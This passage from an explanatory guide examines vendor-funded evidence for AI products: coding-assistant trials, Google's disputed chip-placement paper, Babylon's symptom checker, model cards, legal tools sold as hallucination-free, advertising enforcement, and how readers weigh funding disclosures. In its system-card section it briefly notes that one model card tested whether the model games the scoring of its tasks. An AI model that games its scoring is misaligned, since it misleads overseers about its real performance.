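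Random assignment can't correct for how someone chose the task, the people and the endpoint beforehand. Peng and colleagues could have repeated their trial with 10,000 freelancers and still measured only how long it takes to write a small web server. METR assigned tasks by a fair coin flip, but the programmers decided which tasks to include. Random assignment also doesn't ensure that results are published. Readers know about Accenture's abandoned trial because Cui and colleagues chose to report it.

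### Vendor bias, different questions and older tools

No independent trial has used the same coding tool, kind of task and endpoint as a vendor-authored one, so these experiments don't yield a developer effect like the 1.7 for teaching programmes. The closest evidence comes from early outside studies of code-completion tools, which, according to He and colleagues, found modest effects or none that they could measure. Some of those studies may have been too small to detect a real gain.

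Much of the gap between the Copilot trial's 56% less time and METR's 19% more probably comes from factors other than who ran the trials. Researchers from Microsoft found a far smaller effect when they studied ordinary work instead of a set task. METR's returning programmers went from slower to faster with AI within about a year, partly because the tools had improved, though the programmers had also become choosier about tasks. At the one company He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in newer codebases but by only 12% in those from before 2022, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The experts in METR's trial worked on old code, while the freelancers in the Copilot trial wrote new code.

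The choice of question can still bias a trial. Becker and colleagues point out that a basic web server is unlike most software work and probably resembles many examples in the AI's training text. A vendor has good reason to pick such a task, whether or not Peng and colleagues picked it for that reason. METR's choice of experts working on code they knew intimately favored the opposite result, since they had the least to gain from help. Lowering the 56% by some standard percentage would not correct for either choice. A manager whose staff maintain a ten-year-old program should set aside the Copilot figure, and one whose staff build small new services should set aside METR's 19%. Both numbers are also out of date for tools bought today.

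## Where a claim is published, and what later checks found

GitHub's Copilot trial and METR's trial of experienced programmers both came out as preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for journal review. Vendors also publish results in journals, on their own websites and in advertisements. A journal article deserves more trust than an advertisement because someone outside the company has read it before publication. But reading a paper is a limited check, and in the best-known dispute over an AI company's journal article, outsiders still lack the data that would settle it.

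### Google's chip-design paper in *Nature*

A section of a computer chip can contain a few hundred large components called macros, such as blocks of memory, and millions of tiny logic gates. The positions of the macros affect wire length, speed and power use, and engineers can spend months on a layout. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) described a Google program that learned the task by reinforcement learning, trying many layouts and receiving a score for each. The program placed the macros one at a time, a simpler method placed the gates roughly, and the score combined estimated wire length with two measures of crowding. *Nature* published the paper, which claimed that in under six hours the method produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics".

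The main evidence came from five sections of Google's own AI chips. On all five, the latest signal was less late in the program's layout than in the human one. But on three of the five, the total lateness of all signals was lower in the human layout, in one case 98 nanoseconds against 170. The program's layout used more power on two sections and more wire on two, in each case by less than 2%. "Comparable" is a fair description of those small differences, but a rather generous one of the lateness results.

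Outsiders could not repeat the test because the chip sections are trade secrets. Markov (2024) notes in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that one of *Nature*'s reviewers had asked for results on public test circuits. The published paper did not include them. Google released code in January 2022, seven months after publication, but some parts were missing.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which they last revised in 2025, rebuilt the missing parts and tested Google's method on public chip designs. They compared it with human experts, a commercial tool from Cadence, an academic program called RePlAce, and simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes many small random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that help. These are the results for one large design:

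| Method | Total wire length | Computing used, in processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Google's method, pre-trained by Google | 33.2 m | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 m | 896 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 m | 0.3 |
| Human experts | 25.9 m | Under 12 hours of work |
| Cadence's tool | 23.1 m | 2.6 |

Google's method did not always lose by this much. Cheng and colleagues ran nine such tests, covering three designs in each of three manufacturing technologies. Simulated annealing produced shorter wires than Google's pre-trained program in seven of them, and Cadence's tool had the shortest wires of all in eight. On total lateness, Google's program beat simulated annealing in more than half of the tests. But total lateness is a very noisy measure. It ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds when Cheng and colleagues trained the program nine times on one design, so readers can't tell from the single result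 per chip section in *Nature* how much of a difference was luck.

### Google's reply and *Nature*'s review

In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied to an earlier version of Cheng and colleagues' study. They objected that the study had skipped pre-training, in which the program first practises on other chips, which they compared to judging a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. They also said that Cheng and colleagues had used a twentieth as many processes to collect training data, stopped training too early, and tested on older chip technologies.

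These objections were serious, and Cheng and colleagues tested them in a 2025 revision. They used the pre-trained program that Google had since released, raised the number of data-collecting processes from 26 to 256, ran twice the training that Google's instructions recommended, and added designs in a 7-nanometre technology. Their overall conclusion stayed the same. They still had half as many data-collecting processes as Google, but they cite Google's own research to argue that more would speed up the training without improving the result.

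The revision also weakened one of the critics' points. In the earlier version, Google's method reduced wire length by up to 10% when it used starting positions from commercial software. Markov had treated this as a serious undisclosed advantage. The gain disappeared in the new tests, as Goldie and colleagues had said it would.

Both sides had a stake in the result. Kahng is the senior researcher behind RePlAce, one of the methods Google said it had beaten. Markov works for Synopsys, which sells competing software, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. Goldie and colleagues say he also co-wrote one of the two evaluations his critique relies on and did not disclose this. Markov also reported a former Google employee's allegations of fraud. Goldie and colleagues deny them and write that the employee told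 a Google investigator he had no evidence for his suspicion.

In September 2023, *Nature* attached a note to the paper saying that its performance claims "have been called into question". The expert who had praised the paper in a commentary in the same issue retracted that commentary. *Nature* then reviewed the paper again, and Goldie and colleagues quote its conclusion that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum by the Google team. Markov objects that the addendum mostly repeats earlier arguments and adds results for only one more private chip section.

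*Nature*'s decision is compatible with the San Diego results. The editors were deciding whether the paper needed correcting, while Cheng and colleagues tested whether the method beats its rivals on designs that anyone can use. The second question matters more to a company considering the method.

Google's strongest evidence is its own use of the program. Goldie and colleagues report that the program laid out 10 sections of one generation of Google's AI chips, 15 of the next and 25 of the one after. They argue that Google would not risk a project worth billions of dollars to support a research paper. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that the chip maker MediaTek has extended the method for its own chips. Markov replies that companies often use their own tools on parts of a chip where a mediocre layout does no harm. Google also says its program beat two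 leading commercial tools in a blind internal comparison in 2020, by 13 to 4 and 15 to 1 with some ties, but that the tools' licences forbid it to publish the details.

Google's use of the layouts in production is good evidence that they are good enough to manufacture. It doesn't show that Cadence's tool would have done worse on the same chips, and only Google could run that comparison. Until it does, a chip designer outside Google should expect the released program to do no better than methods that need much less computation.

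### Babylon's symptom checker

Babylon Health offered a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms, suggested possible causes and advised them where to seek care. In June 2018 the company posted a preprint and announced to the press that its system matched human doctors. The preprint, *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018), came mostly from Babylon's staff.

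Razzaki and colleagues used 100 written cases, each describing a patient with a known condition. Family doctors played the patients, and seven other doctors and the chatbot questioned them. Each doctor saw between 47 and 78 of the cases, and the chatbot saw all 100. The chatbot's list of possible conditions contained the right one in 80.0% of cases, and the doctors' lists did in 83.9% on average. In both groups, about 44% of the listed conditions were relevant. A senior doctor who did not know which answers came from the chatbot rated its advice on where to seek care as safe in 97.0% of cases, against 93.1% for the doctors.

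The company's claim that these results are comparable holds only for the average doctor. In the individual results, six of the seven doctors named the right condition more often than the chatbot. The seventh scored 64.1%, and without that doctor the average would have been about 87%. With only 100 cases, the 95% interval around the chatbot's 80% runs from roughly 71% to 87%, so the data fit both a chatbot that equals most doctors and one that is clearly worse.

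The design also helped the chatbot. Every case described a condition that Babylon's system already covered, and the doctors had to pick their diagnoses from its list, which left out skin conditions, pregnancy and children's illnesses. The people playing the patients were doctors, some of them Babylon employees, who would describe symptoms more clearly than most patients do. Razzaki and colleagues disclosed all of this and said they preferred accurate answers to realistic ones.

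The quality ratings depended heavily on who gave them. The senior doctor rated 83% of the chatbot's lists "okay" or better, within the range for the human doctors. Two of Babylon's own doctors passed only about half of the chatbot's lists. One of them rated every human doctor above the chatbot, passing 77% to 94% of their lists. The headline claim left this out, though the preprint reported it in full.

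Four months later *The Lancet* published a critique by Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018), *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*. Many people were already using symptom checkers by then. According to Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot*, Babylon said that people in several regions had used its checker more than 1.7 million times. Wong told Undark that developers can launch and change such tools very quickly, although "the potential effects that they have are huge". The version in the preprint was not yet on sale when Babylon announced the result, so outsiders could not test it, as with OpenAI's preview of o3. Razzaki and colleagues wrote that the paper was for general information and academic purposes and that nobody should rely on it for anything else, which is hard to reconcile with a press launch.

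Later research on similar tools was less favourable. Olsen's *Symptom checkers' diagnostic, triage accuracy is low* describes a review of ten studies covering 48 symptom checkers. The checkers listed the correct diagnosis first in 19% to 38% of cases. This does not refute Babylon's 80%, because Razzaki and colleagues counted a case as correct if the right condition appeared anywhere in the list. But a reader who saw only the two headline figures would probably think they measure the same thing.

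### System cards

When a company releases an AI model, it often publishes a model card or system card, a document that describes the model and the company's tests of it. The company decides what goes into the card, and nobody outside the company has to approve it.

The best model cards contain far more than would fit in a journal article. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared recent documents from five leading developers. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reported attacks on the model by several outside organisations, along with tests of biological and hacking risks. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 covered subjects as specific as whether the model games the scoring of its tasks. Across 100 model cards, however, more than 90% included technical details, while fewer than half covered many of the topics that matter most for safety.

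Even a model card that covers safety may not give readers anything they can check. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how anyone tested it or which failures they saw. How much a card disclosed depended more on which company wrote it than on how many people used the model.

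Some products have no card. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) searched the public documents of 14 widely used image and video generators for child safety tests. Of the published cards, only those for OpenAI's Sora models had sections on the subject. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. The paper warns that a company may have safeguards it has not documented, so a missing card is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that the product is unsafe.

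Outside reviewers see some of this work, but usually under conditions the developer sets. OpenAI, for example, had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found that none of the cards it examined included information about certification, such as confirmation of the results by an outside body. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous third-party assessment of the leading companies' safety and security practices. Without such assessment, a reader who doubts a figure in a card has to wait for someone to rerun the test, which outsiders can seldom do when the company designed the test and keeps it private.

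### Legal research tools "free" of invented citations

Language models sometimes invent court cases, which can embarrass a lawyer who cites one. Several companies therefore sell research tools that search a legal database and then write an answer from the results. In 2023, Casetext advertised this method as "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters advertised it as avoiding them, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

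*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2024), a preregistered Stanford study, tested these tools and found that LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. GPT-4, a general chatbot, did worse. The results support the vendors' claim that searching a database first reduces hallucinations, but contradict their suggestion that it eliminates them.

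A vendor could defend a guarantee about citations by saying it means only that every cited case exists. But an answer can cite a real case and still misstate what the court decided, and a lawyer who read "hallucination-free" on a product page would probably expect the answers to be right too. A paper normally has to define such terms, but advertisements seldom do.

The Stanford test dates from 2024, and newer models may make fewer of these errors. It is better evidence that the slogan was wrong when the companies used it than of how often today's tools make errors.

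### Substantiation

In the United States, an advertiser must have evidence for a factual claim before making it, a requirement lawyers call substantiation. A regulator therefore only has to show that the company lacked an adequate basis for the claim when it made it, not that the claim is false. How much evidence the company needs depends on the claim. If the clot company advertises "80% of cases", it needs a test that supports the 80% in the kind of patients the advertisement mentions.

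The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices advertising, applied this rule to Workado, which sold a tool for judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. Workado claimed that the tool was over 98% accurate across text from all kinds of AI programs, according to the Federal Register (2025). In April 2025, the FTC alleged that the company had trained the model only on academic writing and that independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text. If half of those texts came from AI, random guessing would have scored about 50%.

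Workado settled, and the commission approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The order bars the company from advertising the tool's accuracy unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". CyberScoop reports that Workado also had to retract its claims and notify its customers. The company can still advertise 98% accuracy if the tool achieves that score in a sound test on general text.

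The 98% figure may have been correct for academic essays, but an accuracy figure applies only to the kind of material tested. According to the commission, Workado's mistake was to advertise the 98% for blog posts and Wikipedia entries as well. Epic's readmission model, which did worse on unusual groups of patients, had a milder version of the same problem.

Lawyers at Crowell & Moring write in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards of evidence for AI products are still developing, but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

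### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

The Texas attorney general raised a similar question about Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose hospital software summarizes patients' records for doctors and nurses, but the result was less clear. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number.

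To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one summary in 100,000 contains a severe error, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. Pieces had produced over 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough material. It could have used software to search them for errors, but that would count only the errors the software recognises.

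The attorney general's office concluded in September 2024 that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied this but signed an agreement to explain its performance claims and its products' possible harms more clearly. The agreement included no fine or admission of wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the dispute. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces stood by its error rate and said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement.

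The settlement doesn't prove that the rate was false. But Pieces also said that the industry had no system for classifying hallucinations by risk and that Pieces was developing one. If so, the word "severe" in its advertisement had no standard meaning, and another company could have counted the same errors differently.

The hospitals' opinions are not fully independent evidence either, because a hospital that owns part of its supplier has a reason to hope that the supplier's figures are right. About a week before the settlement, Pieces announced $25 million in new investment, and two health systems were prominent among the investors.

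### How many products have a published study

Few companies are sued, so a buyer will more often face a product with little public evidence. Researchers have counted the public evidence most carefully for software that reads medical images in Europe. Such products need a CE mark, which shows that they meet European Union requirements.

Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) listed 100 CE-marked products from 54 vendors and found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of them. Antonissen and colleagues later surveyed 173 products, covering papers up to March 2023, and found no such evidence for 34% of them. The share had improved, but because the list had grown, the number of products without peer-reviewed evidence barely changed, from 64 to about 59.

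A published paper may also not be independent of the vendor, since vendors supplied money or authors for more than half of the recent ones. The paper may cover a version that the vendor has since replaced. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, a review of the evidence for software that looks for lung cancer, included studies of earlier versions of each product but excluded studies of research prototypes.

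Some vendors have no paper for a good reason. Their product may be too new, or a small company may have shown its evidence to the regulator without writing it up for a journal. Readers can't check that evidence, though. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* examined 14 certified products from 13 vendors. Several products with published papers, including a tuberculosis detector on the market since 2014, had no entry in the EU's database of medical devices.

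### What a venue tells a reader

Publication in a journal means that some specialists have read the paper and that the authors had to respond to their comments. Those responses can be useful in themselves. *Nature* released the reviewers' correspondence with the Google team, and Markov used it to establish how the program positioned the macros. Journals also have a procedure for complaints, though in this case readers waited a year between the warning note and the outcome.

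Papers in more prestigious venues do not always disclose more. Babylon's preprint gave the result for each of the seven doctors, so readers could calculate that one of them had pulled the average down. The *Nature* paper had gone through review, but it left out how many macros each chip section contained. The preprint's main weakness was therefore easier for readers to find than the journal article's.

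Readers cannot tell from any venue which studies a company ran but did not publish. Even in journal articles on violence risk tools, the designers reported better results than independent researchers did. Preregistration gives readers some protection, but of the tests in this section, only the Stanford researchers' test of legal tools was preregistered.

Reviewers also seldom rerun an analysis, because authors seldom give them everything they would need. Cheng and colleagues did provide what was needed, at least for simulated annealing. They published their code, test designs and the scripts for running them, and in the final paper they thank a reviewer and other members of the research community for independently replicating their annealing results.

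## Experiments on how readers weigh industry authorship

A statement that a vendor paid for a study helps readers only if they adjust their trust in the study by about the right amount. Readers often see no such statement, as with the 25 studies of violence risk tools that did not disclose that an author had designed or translated the tool. Medical researchers have tested how readers respond to these statements, usually by giving doctors the same study with and without one.

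### Doctors and invented drugs

*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim and colleagues, 2012) used abstracts of trials of three invented drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. Of the 503 specialists in internal medicine invited, 269 took part, and each read three abstracts. The trials had high, medium or low rigour, based on features such as randomisation, the number of patients and how many dropped out. Each abstract either named one of 12 large drug companies as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, or named no funder. According to NEJM Clinician, the company version also gave the lead author a financial tie, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the funding from the effect of the tie.

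The doctors had more confidence in the rigorous trials and were more willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. But at the same level of rigour, they trusted a company's trial less than one paid for by the NIH or by an unnamed funder, as The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* explains. They also rated the company's trials as less rigorous, although the abstracts described the same methods.

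This worried the researchers. Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012) reports their view that a trial's credibility should depend more on its rigour than on its funding. An editorial in the same issue of the journal was titled "Believe the data", but a post on the journal's blog, NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), defended the doctors.

It is reasonable for the doctors to trust company-funded trials less if companies are more likely than other funders to withhold data, leave other trials unpublished or hire ghostwriters, since an abstract doesn't show whether any of this happened. The Incidental Economist makes this argument but adds that a list of scandals doesn't show how common the problem is. The experiment can't settle how much doubt was right either, because the drugs were invented and there was no true effect to check the doctors' confidence against.

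### Doctors who did not know the aim

The doctors in the 2012 experiment knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying disclosure of funding. Some may have given the sceptical answer because it seemed the proper one.

In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues took 75 real abstracts of industry-funded trials, all with conclusions in favour of the drug, and disguised the names. Each of 354 French general practitioners read one abstract and rated their confidence in its conclusion from 0 to 10. Some versions did not mention money, some named the funder, and some also listed the authors' financial ties. The doctors did not know that there were different versions.

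Naming the funder raised the average rating by 0.2 points, and naming both the funder and the ties lowered it by 0.4. Neither difference was significant. But the researchers had planned the trial to detect only a large effect, and the interval around the second figure runs from −1.3 to 0.4, so the trial could have missed a modest drop, or even one of a full point.

In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists gave an average credibility rating of 4.64 to abstracts that disclosed industry funding and 4.76 to those that did not, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial's result mattered more, with positive abstracts scoring 4.29 and negative ones 5.10. The psychiatrists seem to have discounted positive results regardless of funding, which is sensible in a field where journals prefer to publish them.

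### Disclosure to peer reviewers

Peer reviewers are better placed than most readers to use a disclosure, since they have the whole manuscript and their job is to find its faults. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* that covered 1,480 manuscripts and 838 reviewers between 2014 and 2018. For each manuscript, some reviewers received an email with the authors' full disclosures and others did not. The journal hides authors' names from reviewers, so they could not guess the conflicts that way.

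The reviewers rated each manuscript from 1 to 5. The average was 2.74 with the disclosures and 2.70 without, a difference of 0.04 (interval −0.05 to 0.14). Manuscripts with a declared conflict averaged 2.96 with the disclosure and 2.85 without, so if anything the reviewers rated them slightly higher when they saw it. This null result is more informative than the French one because the trial was large enough to rule out a difference of about 0.4 points, which the journal's editors had said earlier it would take to change their decision on a paper.

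Only 115 of the 525 manuscripts with a declared conflict listed money from a company, and more of them listed government grants. For those 115, the difference was 0.03, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.30. The trial was not designed to compare types of funder, but even the bottom of that interval is well short of the 0.4 that editors considered important.

In a later survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received disclosures remembered receiving them. Reviewers in general said that conflicts of interest matter and that they could correct for them. But when John and colleagues asked what score they would have given if they had been in the other group, their answers averaged 2.67, while their actual scores averaged 2.69.

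Magnus Løberg, a Norwegian researcher quoted by Tidsskriftet (2020), did not find this surprising. He suggested that reviewers judge quality by whether something was done correctly, and that a disclosure may affect credibility instead. This only partly explains the result, because the American doctors did rate company trials as less rigorous, and the Dutch psychiatrists' credibility ratings hardly changed.

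The lack of instructions may matter more. Nobody tells reviewers how to handle a conflict, for example by recommending rejection or checking the statistics twice. John and colleagues suggest that editors could send papers with serious conflicts to an extra reviewer or a specialist in methods. Loewenstein told Carnegie Mellon University that medicine thinks disclosure has dealt with the problem, and that the experiment is further evidence that it has not. Disclosure may still make researchers think twice before accepting money. It also lets others study the link between funding and results, and reviewers could hardly have measured the developer effect without it.

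### Officials and large effects

Policymakers and the people who brief them often decide whether to buy or fund something based on a few studies. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested how well 400 government officials, aid agency staff and researchers learn from studies, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, such as cash payments to families whose children go to school. They then saw results from new studies and assigned the probabilities again.

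There is a correct way to do this if beliefs and errors both follow bell curves. The new estimate gets the weight

k = (variance of the old belief) / (variance of the old belief + variance of the new estimate).

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2, and a study then reports a rise of 6. If the study's standard error is 1, the official should move 4/5 of the way from 2 to 6 and expect 5.2 points. If the standard error is 4, the official should move only 1/5 of the way and expect 2.8.

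Participants gave too little weight to precision, so an imprecise study changed their expectations nearly as much as a precise one. They also gave more weight to better-than-expected results than to worse-than-expected ones. In this setting, the two errors together could leave people expecting an effect almost 10% too large, with a 95% interval 31% too narrow. Researchers made the same mistakes as officials, though they started with lower expectations. Participants did better when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals.

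*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) found that 1,713 US local government employees gave much more weight to the size of a programme's effect than to how it had been measured. Each compared pairs of invented programmes on 15 features and said which, if any, they would recommend. A large effect made a recommendation 28 percentage points more likely than no effect did. Replacing a focus group with a randomised experiment added 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant, and raising the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added 3.2. Participants also rated the evaluation as more trustworthy when the effect was large, although nothing else had changed. This is a problem when reading vendors' studies, because a small trial that reaches significance usually overstates the effect.

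Large effects also drew more than 10 points more recommendations when they were given as percentage changes than when they were given in percentage points or standard deviations. A vendor whose tool cuts an error rate from 5% to 4% can correctly describe this as "20% fewer errors".

Spohn and colleagues got replies from only 0.7% of the people they emailed, and their 15 features did not include who ran the evaluation. In other experiments, officials paid more attention to the strength of evidence. Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, found that US education officials preferred larger studies. In the experiment described in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases*, strong evidence, meaning several large studies, raised policymakers' support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale. A plain contrast between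 strong and weak evidence is probably easier to notice than one row in a table of 15.

The source of a recommendation can also outweigh a difference in estimated effects. *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, by Vivalt, Coville and Kc, found that policymakers accepted a programme with an estimated effect on enrolment 5.0 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it.

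### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts are one kind of claim about AI that can be checked against outcomes to see who believed too little. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

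| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
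| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment so far.

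The leaders' predictions look worse under a stricter rule. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, counts a prediction as a miss if it had not come true by its deadline. Only one of its five settled forecasts was a hit, and the misses include predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. In *2025 in AI predictions*, one forecaster gives a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems, during 2025. None did, but OpenAI's agents solved one about nine months after the deadline. The median researcher's forecast was off by 28 years.

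In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very fast progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. At 75%, a development predicted to take 12 months would take 16.

Sceptics' records are mixed as well. In November 2024 the critic Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Its revenue grew 22% that year and the next, and 30% in the first half of 2026, as Luu points out in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* Gary Marcus, another critic, correctly predicted that no AI system would complete more than four tasks on an agreed list by the end of 2025. But he also dismissed a forecast of progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy", and that progress then happened.

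### Why a forecast is not a product test

A forecast about AI can come true through anyone's product, but a vendor's study makes a claim about one product in one setting. Forecasters also commit themselves before the outcome happens, so they can't drop the bad weeks or report only the best of ten versions afterwards, as someone running a study can. This makes a public forecast with a date more like a preregistered study than a marketing brochure.

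The forecasts in the table are also less independent than they look. If AI progress speeds up, nearly all of them turn out too low, so they amount to far fewer than five separate tests of people's judgement. A slowdown would have made the same forecasters look too optimistic.

OpenAI's o3 shows that readers can make both kinds of error about one benchmark. Buyers who expected the released model to match the preview's FrontierMath score expected too much. Anyone who concluded from the lower score that AI would remain bad at mathematics made a larger mistake, because models passed 90% the following year. Todd's scores are good evidence against dismissing AI companies' claims about where the technology is heading, but they are no reason to believe a company's figure for how many sepsis cases its alarm catches.

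### What the label adds

*Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* cites a review in which industry-funded studies were 1.24 times as likely as others to report that a treatment worked. Suppose half the drugs tested in trials are effective, and independent trials are favourable for 80% of the effective drugs and 20% of the rest. Then half of the independent trials are favourable, and a drug with a favourable result in one has an 80% chance of being effective. Companies' trials would be favourable 1.24 times as often, or 62% of the time.

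The share of favourable trials could rise from 50% to 62% in two simple ways. If companies hide failures or skew the analysis, so that 44% of useless drugs get a favourable result, the chance that a drug with a favourable result works drops to 65%. If companies instead run honest trials but are better at picking drugs, so that 70% of theirs work, 62% of their trials will also be favourable. A favourable result then means a 90% chance that the drug works, and a reader who trusted it less because of the company's name would judge the drug less accurately.

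Readers can't tell from the label alone which of these is happening, but they often can from the study's design. A company has little room to hide failures in a preregistered trial that has a strong comparator and reports every endpoint, so knowing who funded it adds little. But when a paper describes a single unregistered test on stored records, the funder's name is one of the few clues that there may have been other, unreported runs.

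## How to discount a vendor's claim, step by step

The funder's name alone is a weak guide, so a reader should examine how the company did the study before calculating a discount. Some studies turn out to be useless for the decision at hand, whatever numbers they report.

### Seven questions to put to a study

*Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) starts with a target question, which names the people, the comparison and the outcome the decision concerns. A buyer of the clot alarm might write "adults on our medical wards, compared with the checklist we use now, judged by how many clots we find." The buyer can then ask seven questions, listed roughly in order of how much the answers tend to change the result.

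1. What exactly did the team measure, and does the decision depend on it? Look in the methods section, since abstracts often shorten "sepsis according to billing codes" to "sepsis". For a benchmark, look for the scoring rule and the harness. If the team measured something very different from the target question, no percentage discount will repair the figure, and the reader can stop here. If the paper never defines the outcome, the figure is unusable until the vendor supplies a definition.

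2. When did the team choose the endpoint? Look for a registration number in the abstract or the methods. Then check in the registry that the entry dates from before the study and names the same primary outcome. No number usually means no registration. That is still normal for benchmarks and tests on stored records, so it isn't a sign of dishonesty, but a p-value just under 0.05 then deserves very little weight.

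3. What did the team compare the product with? Look for a description of the control group or, for a benchmark, the version, tools and effort setting of each rival model. If the paper mentions only "usual care", or names a rival without its version, the comparator may well be weak. Ask the vendor how much the product gains over the reader's present practice.

4. How many independent cases, sites and attempts are there? The results tables should give the numbers, as should the flow diagram, a chart of how many people entered and left the study. Count patients with the condition rather than all patients, and hospitals rather than records. A million scores from one hospital still come from one hospital. A missing count is a bad sign, because nobody can calculate a percentage without it.

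5. Which cases did the team leave out? Read the exclusion criteria and compare the number analysed with the number enrolled. As a worst case, count every missing case as a failure, as a reader can with the 23 problems that OpenAI left out of SWE-bench Verified. If the paper doesn't say how many cases the team started with, assume that some are missing, since most collections of records contain a few that a program can't use.

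6. What did the team run and not report? Compare the outcomes in the methods section with those in the results, and search trial registries for the product's name. Hardly any paper lists unreported runs, so a reader learns nothing about a particular vendor from their absence. It is better to ask the vendor for a list of every study of the product, including abandoned ones. A refusal is more informative than a gap in a paper.

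7. Can an outsider check the result? Look for a statement on data and code near the end of the paper, and find out whether the tested version is on sale and whether its licence forbids publishing test results. If the paper is silent on all of this, assume that nobody outside can check it. Where a check is cheap, running it is better than estimating a discount, and a computer-checked proof needs no discount at all.

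### Reporting guidelines and a tool for judging bias

In medicine, three published documents cover much of the same material in more detail. Two are reporting guidelines, which list what authors should disclose. The third, PROBAST+AI, helps readers judge how far to trust what was disclosed.

| Document | Kind of study | What it demands | Questions it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Building or testing a prediction model | 27 items, including where the data came from, how the team defined the outcome, why the sample was large enough, how it handled missing data, who paid, and whether others can get the protocol, data and code | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 |
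| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials of AI tools | 14 items on top of the usual ones for trials, including the version of the tool, what happened to unusable input, how staff used the output, and an analysis of errors | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Judging a prediction model that others built or tested | Answers to 16 questions about how the team built the model and 18 about how it tested the model, covering participants, predictors, outcome and analysis | 1, 4, 5 |

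A team can follow a reporting guideline and still have done a poor study. If a company tests its clot alarm on 30 patients from one ward and says so clearly, it has reported well, but the result is still of little use elsewhere. The guidelines are most useful for spotting omissions. An omission means more in a journal that requires the checklist, where the authors were prompted for the missing item, than in a press release.

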